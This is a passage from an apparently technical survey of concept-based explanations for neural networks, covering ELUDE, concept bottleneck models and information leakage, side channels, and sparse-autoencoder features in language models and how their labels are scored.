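RMSE is the root mean squared error, and η can be any permitted rule for combining the concepts. If every rule is permitted, the square of this error is E[Var(f | C)], the variance that Latent SHAP also could not explain. ELUDE's first stage permits only weighted sums, so its error can overstate how much the concepts leave unexplained.

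For concepts computed from the embedding, Kůr and colleagues also prove that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

RE is the error in rebuilding the embedding from the concepts, and FE is the error in the output when the rest of the network runs on the rebuilt embedding. L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the embedding. If L is 3 and RE is 0.1, the remainder is at most 0.3. The guarantee doesn't cover ELUDE's human labels, which don't come from the embedding. It also doesn't make the concepts understandable, since using the whole embedding as a single "concept" would bring all three errors to zero.

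### Credit that attributes may not deserve

The opposite error is to give the attributes too much credit. Suppose a network labels 50 of 100 photographs "bedroom" purely because of soft lamplight. Beds appear in 45 of those photographs and in five of the others. The rule "bed means bedroom" reproduces 90 of the 100 predictions, although painting out every bed would change none of them. If ELUDE fitted the embedding first, the lamplight would explain all 100 and the bed would get no credit. When both parts could explain the same predictions, the credit goes to whichever part is fitted first, which in ELUDE is the attributes.

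Real explanations depend heavily on such correlations. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied a version of ELUDE's first stage to one scene network twice, once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal. The most important attributes for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", only the Pascal explanation included "dog". Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. Since the network was the same, the differences must come from the images and their labels.

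Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether networks recognise the attributes more accurately than the scenes those attributes are supposed to explain. They trained simple classifiers on a network's embeddings and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each attribute or scene is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for attributes and 37.5 per cent for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while "toilet" scored 39.9, "shower" 18.8 and "bathtub" 11.1. A network that recognises bathrooms better than these objects may not be using the objects to identify the room. This evidence is only suggestive, because several weak clues can together provide strong evidence for a scene, and the scene network was trained on scenes but not on objects.

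The fitting rule also matters. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene networks in six ways, varying how the explanation recorded concepts and which of the network's outputs it tried to match. For a typical category, any two explanations shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts. Some of the disagreement is artificial, because the team removed correlated concepts separately for each way of recording them, leaving different lists to choose from. But explanations that drew on the same list could also differ. For "bedroom", matching all the network's outputs gave "bed", "building" and "pillow" as the top three, while matching only the predicted category gave "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan".

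They also found that IBD's restriction to positive weights could change its chosen concepts almost completely. This casts doubt on one of Zhou and colleagues' findings. When the network VGG16 correctly labelled a photograph of a crosswalk, IBD listed "airplane" among the main contributions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network was right for the wrong reason, but IBD might have listed "airplane" because its weights had to be positive. Editing the photograph and rerunning the network would help to decide between these explanations.

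### One prediction in two parts

The indoor/outdoor network has the simplest explanation, with six attributes. The weights favour "outdoor" for sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87), and "indoor" for floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61).

Consider a photograph of a covered railway platform that the network labels "outdoor". Ramaswamy and colleagues did not fit a remainder for this network because the attributes alone came within two points of the ceiling, so the one here is invented. Suppose it has one direction, U maps the embedding to 1.5, the weight in V is 0.6, and the constant term is zero.

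| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Sky | +2.14 |
| Building | +0.87 |
| Floor | −1.59 |
| Wall | −1.32 |
| Ceiling | −0.61 |
| **Named part** | **−0.51** |
| Unnamed direction (1.5 × 0.6) | +0.90 |
| **Total** | **+0.39** |

The named features point to "indoor", but the unnamed direction reverses the prediction. A list of attributes alone would have given the wrong label or, if it showed only the largest weight, suggested that the sky determined the prediction. Including the remainder shows the reader that the prediction depends on something the attributes don't capture. A remainder near zero would be harder to interpret, because several unnamed directions could have large effects that cancel, as the adjectives did in the toy review.

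The named part also requires someone to label the attributes in the photograph, since ELUDE uses human labels and not the network's estimates. In an online study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to mark which attributes were present and then to pick the network's prediction from four options. Participants found 72 per cent of the attributes present when they had eight to check, and 57 per cent when they had 32. The resulting scores pointed to the network's prediction about 64 per cent of the time with either number of attributes. Participants who saw example photographs of each category instead of attributes were right 60 per cent of the time. The study used only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the network, so perfect labelling would have scored 100 per cent.

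### Naming what is left

To interpret the remainder, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values along each direction. At ranks 1 and 2, they could not match the directions to any concept. At rank 4, one direction seemed to correspond to castle-like buildings and another to people eating. At rank 8, they found directions for shop windows and golf courses. They propose adding such concepts to the list of attributes, which should reduce the rank needed.

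These names are tentative because only the product VU affects the explanation's output, and many different sets of directions can give the same product. For example, two directions can be replaced by their sum and difference without changing any prediction, if V changes to match. A direction that looks like "castles" in one training run may therefore be mixed with "people eating" in the next. Adding the named concept to the attributes, as proposed, is a good test of the name. If labelling castles and refitting lowers the required rank, the name has captured something in the remainder.

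People may be able to name a remainder once and reuse the names for other classifiers. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-scene network into separate classifiers, each choosing among the scenes in one group, and kept the 14 that made varied predictions. The remainder learned from the 16-group network helped explain these classifiers much better than random directions did, though not as well as remainders fitted to each classifier. It apparently describes information in the embedding that the attributes lack, not just quirks of one classifier.

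They warn against using a low rank to claim that a network is sufficiently interpretable. In the 16-group network, adding eight unnamed dimensions raised the share of predictions that the explanation reproduced by about 30 percentage points. A remainder that is small because it has few dimensions can still decide a large share of the predictions.

### Later ways of dividing the prediction

*UFO*, a direct successor to *ELUDE*, measured how much less closely an explanation matches the network when it uses human labels. The table shows how far each explanation is, on average, from matching all the network's outputs, so lower is better. In the first row, each concept can take any value that a linear function of the embedding can produce, while the second row uses yes-or-no human labels.

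| Values of the concepts | Indoor or outdoor | 16 scene groups | 20 common scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, from the embedding | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |
| Yes or no, from human labels | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues see this as a trade-off between faithfulness and understandability. The trend isn't perfectly steady, since probabilities, which they rank between the two for understandability, did worst on the indoor/outdoor network at 6.79. They also note that a concept's number may carry information about other, unlabelled concepts. If so, the better fit in the first row comes partly from an unnamed remainder mixed into the numbers for named concepts. ELUDE at least separates the remainder from the named attributes. *UFO* classes ELUDE as most understandable and least faithful, but this describes only its attributes.

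*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the images instead of the score. A trained selector sends some images to a model made of logical rules about named concepts, and this model learns to imitate the network. The remaining images go to a residual network, and the process repeats on them. It stops when the rules cover at least 90 per cent of the images or the last residual network's accuracy falls below 70 per cent.

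The rules explain the images they cover entirely in named concepts, but images left to the residual network get no explanation. Rules can also express "both or neither", which ELUDE's weighted sum of attributes cannot. Ghosh and colleagues use only concepts that the network's embeddings predict reasonably well, so they are less likely to explain a bathroom by objects the network barely detects. But the selector is itself a neural network, so readers can't easily see why it sent an image to one set of rules and not another.

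A remainder can also be part of the classifier, as in some concept bottleneck models. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), this preserves performance but reduces faithfulness somewhat.

The most recent approach tries to name everything. CRAFT and FACE, the two methods that split embeddings into concepts, leave a person to name each concept afterwards. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names first:

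1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a category, such as "pointy ears" for cats.
2. CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, rates how well each phrase fits each part of each image.
3. The program keeps these ratings fixed and finds one direction in the classifier's embedding for each phrase, so that ratings and directions together rebuild the embeddings as closely as possible.
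4. For a new image, it keeps the directions fixed and calculates how strongly each is present.

The table compares this method, called LAD, with FACE when the program adds the most important concepts back (insertion) or removes them (deletion). Higher scores are better in both tests.

| Images | Insertion, LAD | Insertion, FACE | Deletion, LAD | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
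| Places365 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| Retinal scans | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |

On everyday photographs, LAD scores about 0.04 lower than FACE on deletion, a loss Akash and colleagues accept in order to have named attributes. It does better on retinal scans, perhaps because signs of eye disease are small, distinct spots that already have medical names. Increasing the number of phrases from ten to 50 also raised the deletion score on ImageNet from 0.860 to 0.953, though 50 phrases are more than most people would want to read.

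LAD has no separate remainder, but unnamed information could still enter in the fourth step, where the program stops using CLIP and sets each phrase's strength to whatever best rebuilds the embedding. The direction for "pointy ears" might then respond to anything in the embedding that resembles it, including a faint texture. Akash and colleagues show that the ratings matter, because deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507 when the program learned them freely instead of taking them from CLIP. A stricter test would keep the method unchanged but use phrases from an unrelated category. If "tuning pegs" and "maple neck" explained cats almost as well as "pointy ears", the names would do little to describe what the classifier uses.

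## Networks built to reason through human concepts

ELUDE and its successors explain an already trained network, so they can only estimate how far it relies on attributes such as "bed" or "sky". A concept bottleneck model is designed to remove that doubt. It first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the features it uses should be the human-defined ones. Yet ELUDE's attributes reproduced only 29 per cent of the predictions of a bird classifier built this way, and later research on concept bottleneck models suggests why.

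### Concepts first, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design for modern neural networks. The model has two parts,

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

where g turns the input x into k concept predictions, and f turns those into a label. The training data must include the true concepts c as well as the true label y. If L_C measures the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the label, there are three ways to train the model:

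- **Independent:** g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y). During training, f sees only true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns as before, and f then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). A small λ puts the label first.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

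| Model | Knee grade (root mean squared error) | Bird species (per cent wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, but it raised the error rate on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. It also let people correct the model. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of just two knee concepts, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The joint model then misclassified 48 per cent of the photographs, compared with 63 per cent for an ordinary network.

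A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse when it received the correct concept values. Its f had evidently learned to use the scores as something other than measures of the concepts they were named after.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

Most of these models use "soft" concepts, meaning g passes on a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. The score can then carry information besides the concept, which researchers call leakage.

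Suppose species A and B both have red wings, and the only concept is "wing is red". The model gives photographs of A a score of 0.91 and photographs of B a score of 0.97. Both are correct, since both round to "yes". But f can compute 100 × (score − 0.94) and convert the result into a probability with the logistic function:

| Photograph | "Wing is red" | Probability of species B |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.91 | 0.05 |
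| Species B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Species A, after a person confirms the red wing | 1.00 | 0.998 |

The model identifies both species even though the concept does not distinguish them, and it explains both answers with the same reason. In the last row, the prediction becomes wrong after a person makes an accurate correction.

Joint training encourages this leak. If both photographs scored 0.97, the average concept error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) would be 0.030, and the label error would be 0.693, because f could do no better than chance. The leak raises the concept error to 0.062 and cuts the label error to 0.049, so it lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 20. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

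In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by giving knee models a single concept each and comparing each model with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The table shows the error for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Model | First concept | Tenth concept | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
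| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only the tenth concept, the joint model predicted the grade nearly as well as with all ten, and far better than the true value of that concept allows. Most of the information in that concept's score must have been about the grade in general.

Training g without the label doesn't always prevent leakage, even though the sequential models in this table stay much closer to the true values. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no" and, without leakage, f should have been right half the time. After sequential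 training it was right 69 per cent of the time.

A soft score depends on how close an image lies to the boundary of the concept, so it also carries information about where the image lies relative to the others. The score for "is a four" correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy, although g was not trained to encode it. A doctor who saw such a model predict a disease well from "increased tremors" therefore could not conclude that tremors are associated with the disease in the data.

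### Concepts read from the species

The bird results have another problem, shared by much of this literature because CUB is its standard benchmark. The attribute labels for each photograph came from a single crowd worker and contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even in a photograph that shows only the head.

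A network can exploit this by recognising the species first and then looking up its attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only 82 per cent of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched the voted labels about 97 per cent of the time. A model that predicted concepts only from what is visible in each photograph could not match them that often, so the high concept accuracy is a sign that the species was informing the concepts.

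Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true concept labels of each photograph, and the best identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. A joint bottleneck model trained with the same labels identified 58 per cent. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a network can detect that a beak is unusually long where the label records only "long". But 37.5 per cent is a useful benchmark for how well birds can be identified from the concept labels alone.

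To trace the rest, they limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on, then measured how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the scores.

| What each score can depend on | Concepts right (%) | Species recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole bird | 95.8 | 72 |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4 | 43 |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0 | 32 |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2 | 16 |

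With patches of 33 pixels, the scores carried roughly as much information about the species as the true concepts do. The smallest patches also lost real evidence, since a wing pattern may not fit inside one. When the 33-pixel model was trained on the voted labels, the patch behind a concept score was near the correct body part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts, because the model often used the head to score body concepts. When it was trained on labels for individual photographs instead, these figures were 59 and 46 per cent.

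### Closing the leak

Independent training stops f from learning to use leaked information, because f is trained only on true concepts. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, accuracy was four points lower with independent training than with joint training.

Another remedy is to pass on only "hard" concepts, each a plain yes or no. In the red-wing example, f would then receive the same input for A and B. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared the two kinds on the bird data. The first column counts a photograph only if the model got all 112 concepts right.

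| Model | All concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, concepts predicted in turn | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The last model predicts each concept taking the earlier ones into account, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. It nearly matched the leaky model, though training took about five times as long.

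However, these scores use the voted labels, so a network that recognises the species can still get every concept right. This remains possible with hard concepts, where each concept score is rounded to yes or no. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a joint model, the share of species they could recover fell only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. The 112 answers allow more than enough combinations to give each species its own code.

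*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps soft scores but constrains them by adding a part that predicts each score from the true concept. In the red-wing example, this part would have to predict the same score for A and B, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 would show up as information beyond the concept.

Adding concepts addresses the cause. If A and B differ in beak shape, a concept for beak shape lets the model separate them by that difference. New concepts usually require more labelling. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoided this by describing concepts in words and using CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to turn each description into a direction in its embedding space. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose from 52 per cent with 170 labelled concepts to 60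 per cent with 527 described ones. The researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a feature dermatologists look for.

But each added concept can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grew with the number of soft concepts, even when they defined the concepts at random. Higher accuracy after adding concepts therefore does not by itself show that the new concepts have filled the gap.

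### A side channel for everything else

A designer can also accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and send the missing information through a separate, unnamed path, called a side channel or residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add one to an already trained network. They first fit a weighted sum of the concept scores, then freeze it and fit a second weighted sum r to the embedding:

label scores = (weights × concept scores) + r(embedding)

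ELUDE fits its parts in the same order, but here the sum is the classifier itself and not an imitation of it.

| Images | Original network (%) | Concepts alone (%) | With residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| Birds | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual changed predictions only when the concepts had given a wrong answer, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The formula also does not cleanly separate the named concepts from other information, because each concept score is computed from the embedding and can carry unnamed information, as in *UFO*.

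When designers train the side channel together with the concepts, the model can come to rely on the side channel instead, because training rewards correct labels and an unrestricted side channel can compute the label itself. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this by replacing the side channel's output with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training data. The paper's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts (the digits) were all they needed.

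To remedy this, they penalise the difference between predictions made with and without the side channel during training. On photographs of celebrities, a model that predicted whether a person was "young" was 84.75 per cent accurate with the penalty and 84.94 per cent without it. The penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair".

Reducing a model's reliance on the side channel lowers accuracy more when f is too simple. A weighted sum cannot express "both or neither", the pattern from the hotel example, so a model with a linear f may need the side channel even when its concepts are complete. On the digit task, linear models were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The penalty also relies on the concept scores containing only concepts. If the scores leak other information, a model could satisfy the penalty by moving the hidden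 information from the side channel into the scores.

Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel might also interfere when people correct a concept, because it could represent the same concept and continue to support the old answer. Havasi and colleagues found little sign of this with a side channel made of 20 or 100 unnamed yes-or-no values. Corrections worked as well as in a model with every concept, immediately on hospital records and after the first one or two groups of attributes were corrected on birds.

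Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the side channel respond to corrections. Their model learns how strongly each unnamed value varies with each concept. For one concept c and one unnamed value r, a correction changes r by

change in r = (covariance of r and c ÷ variance of c) × change in c

If a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the unnamed value, raising the concept by 2 raises the unnamed value by 1. Training also penalises the model for predicting wrong labels after its concepts are corrected, which discourages it from ignoring them. Marcou and colleagues tested the model with most concepts removed, leaving 22 of the 112 for birds. They report that it was more accurate than competing models and that corrections remained effective.

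The concepts themselves can also contain a side channel. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers but show the user a single score, so a prediction can depend on information that the score leaves out. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5 per cent of the birds, while a simple classifier given only the displayed scores identified 52.2 per cent. In a version trained on the voted labels, blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered that concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases.

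### Concept bottlenecks for language models

Text rarely comes with concept labels, so designers now mostly get the concepts from a language model. They can also use features found inside a language model, which the next section covers. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) classifies hate speech using plain adjectives as concepts, and a language model rates how well each adjective fits a text. It argues that people can easily check an adjective, whereas earlier systems used free-form phrases that mixed topics, targets and styles of language.

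Asking a language model to rate every concept for every text is expensive. DBpedia, a collection of 560,000 encyclopedia entries, would need about 267 million queries for 476 concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper method:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A network that embeds sentences scores how similar each text is to each concept.
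3. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed it for a different label from the one the text has.
4. A language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores in its concept layer.
5. A weighted sum of the concept layer's outputs predicts the label.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, is both the starting point for the concept models and the ordinary network in the last column.

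| Texts | Concepts, no correction step | Concepts, with correction step | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction step, the accuracy gap is at most 0.6 points, and the concept model is more accurate on two datasets. This model is still a standard baseline. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which puts concept stages at several layers of a network, uses it for comparison on news topics.

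This accuracy may not come from the concepts themselves, because the correction step uses the true label to set the target concept scores. If a customer writes that a restaurant was overpriced but wonderful, and the review is labeled positive, the correction step sets the target for "overpriced" to zero. The concept layer therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", and its scores partly predict the label.

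Sun and colleagues' own case study fits this reading. When they switched off the concept "overpriced" in the model for Yelp reviews, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found overpricing mentioned in 2,162 of those reviews. In the other 564, about a fifth, the concept had apparently contributed to the negative label even though the review didn't complain about price, but the language model may have missed some complaints.

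They also asked crowd workers to rate how well the texts that most activated a concept matched its name, and the average rating was 4.1 out of 5. This is good evidence that the names fit the clearest cases, but the ratings would not reveal leakage, which can lie in small differences between texts that all fit the name. In a second survey, workers chose which of two models gave the better explanation. This measures plausibility, although Sun and colleagues call it a test of faithfulness.

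For a model that writes text, no list of concepts could determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, a concept layer and an unnamed layer side by side. To keep the unnamed layer from taking over the concepts, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in that layer's output while training the layer to make the classifier fail. They then tested whether setting a concept to a high value made the model write the right kind of text:

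| Texts | Number of concepts | Success with this training (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82 | 57 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95 | 69 |
| News topics | 4 | 85 | 52 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76 | 21 |

The training clearly gives people better control, but the concepts still do not explain the text. Four news topics can account for very little of the choice between one word and the next, so nearly all of that choice has to come from the unnamed layer. This differs from a classifier, where the side channel fills gaps in the concepts. In this model the side channel determines most of the output, and the few concepts adjust it.

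### Measuring the leak

If the true concept values are known, leakage has a direct measure. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the concept-to-label leakage score,

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and I is the amount by which knowing a concept reduces it. The score is the extra share of the uncertainty that the predicted concept ĉ removes compared with the true concept c. In the red-wing example, with both species equally common, the true answer removes none of the uncertainty and the model's score removes all of it, so CTL is 1.

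A low CTL value can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a design that models uncertainty about its concepts. A fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so training did not lead it to encode extra information in them. CTL should therefore be reported with a test of whether the concepts determine the prediction, such as Debot and Marra's score.

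A shuffling test can detect leakage without true concept values, which language-model bottlenecks often lack. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concept information so that the concept names no longer fit the images. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing, and any accuracy above that is leakage. By this test, a widely used image model that gets its concept scores from CLIP leaked strongly.

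The test with unrelated phrases, suggested earlier for LAD, would settle the doubt about Sun and colleagues' correction step. If accuracy on Yelp stayed near 98 per cent with such phrases, the correction step alone would be supplying the information needed to predict the label.

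## Features read out of language models and the labels people give them

In a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts and training makes the network use them. With language models that are already trained, researchers usually first use a program to extract features from the network's embeddings, then try to identify what each feature means with the help of people or other language models.

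### From neurons to sparse features

Each layer of a network contains neurons, units that output one number each. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This complicates the simplest way to read a network, which is to find out what makes each neuron active. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the overlap between features' directions that Gorton and Lewis also used to explain adversarial examples.

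Suppose a layer has two neurons but the network represents three features. "Rugby" adds (1, 0) to the embedding, "tax law" adds (0, 1) and "Ireland" adds (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is then active for both rugby and Ireland, and the second for both tax law and Ireland. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although each feature has its own direction.

An embedding of (0.7, 0.7) is still ambiguous, because it could mean Ireland alone or some rugby together with some tax law. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) resolves such cases by assuming that few features are active at once. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the embedding has numbers, and rewrites each embedding x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

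f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) lists how strongly each feature is active, σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the training loss as

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)) + α L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures what the features fail to capture. S penalizes feature activity and is often the sum of the features' strengths. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but increases the reconstruction error. Some designs add the third term to bring features that are never active back into use, and some replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features.

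In the example, "Ireland" at a strength of 1 has a penalty of λ, while rugby and tax law at 0.7 each have a penalty of 1.4λ together. Both options rebuild the embedding exactly, so training favours "Ireland". That will usually be right, but a text about how rugby clubs are taxed would also be read as "Ireland".

An SAE's features apply to any text, whereas T-EBAnO's MLWE clusters group the words of one text. SAE features can have measurable errors in at least three places: the reconstruction, the label and the choice of dictionary.

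### What the features leave out

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. To test a reconstructed embedding, they ran the rest of the network on it and measured how well the network still predicted the next word. They scored this on a scale where 0 per cent is the result with an embedding of zeros and 100 per cent is the result with the original embedding.

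| Features in the dictionary | Active at once | Reconstruction error | Performance recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0 |

A dictionary 128 times larger removes a little over half the error. The 98 per cent in the last row is measured from a very poor baseline, because blanking out a whole layer does enormous damage. If blanking raised the network's loss by 7 units, the missing 2 per cent would be 0.14 units, enough to lower the typical probability of the correct next word by 13 per cent.

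Some of the reconstruction error comes from features that a small SAE lacks. The SAE with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 has nothing close to it. Where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22 per cent higher than elsewhere, and the larger SAE's was 13 per cent higher. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE.

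The reconstruction error is the difference between the original embedding and the one the SAE rebuilds. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) add this error back to the rebuilt embedding during experiments so that using the SAE doesn't change the network's output. The error can therefore still affect a prediction, but no labelled feature accounts for its effect.

### Writing a label and scoring it

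Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers give a language model passages in which a feature is active and have it write a short description. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with new passages and have the model predict which ones activate the feature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested feature labels for SAEs with about 32,000 features each, using 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

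A label can fit a feature's strongest examples well and still describe the feature poorly. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 words in a sample of a million, and a language model given only the strongest examples labels it "names of courts in legal citations".

| Strength of activity | Words | Words that are court names |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 98 |
| Medium | 300 | 180 |
| Weak | 600 | 72 |
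| **All** | **1,000** | **350** |

Suppose the sample also contains 150 court names on which the feature is inactive. Precision, the share of words activating the feature that fit the label, is 350/1,000, or 35 per cent. Recall, the share of court names that activate the feature, is 350/500, or 70 per cent. Among only the 100 words that activate the feature most strongly, precision would be 98 per cent.

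Low precision means that the feature usually responds to something the label omits, while low recall means that it is inactive in cases where the label implies it should be active. A test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages could easily miss low recall, because inactive passages chosen at random would hardly ever contain a court name. If the active passages covered all activation strengths evenly, this label would score roughly (0.35 + 1)/2, or 0.68, which is not far below Paulo and Belrose's average.

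The choice of score matters even more for rare concepts. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) simulate a neuron that is active on 5 per cent of images and compare it with two concepts. The scores below follow from the paper's probabilities.

| Score | Concept in 5% of images | Concept in 0.1% of images |
|---|---|---|
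| Accuracy | 96% | 95% |
| Precision | 60% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy hardly separates the two labels, although the second accounts for less than a fiftieth of the neuron's activity.

Yan and colleagues also prove how far a label's score on a sample can be from its true score. If a program picks the best of |C| candidate labels by accuracy on n images, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen label is at most 2r worse than the best candidate, where

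r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 4.6 percentage points. For precision, only the images that activate the neuron count towards n, so if there are 500 of them, the limit rises to 21 points. For recall on a concept that appears in ten images, the formula gives no useful limit.

To show how much a label depends on the sample, they also draw 100 new samples from the same images, label the neuron again each time, and report the set of labels that covers 95 of the 100 runs. Their guarantee that this set contains the right label assumes that that label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. Their proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although all the runs reuse one dataset.

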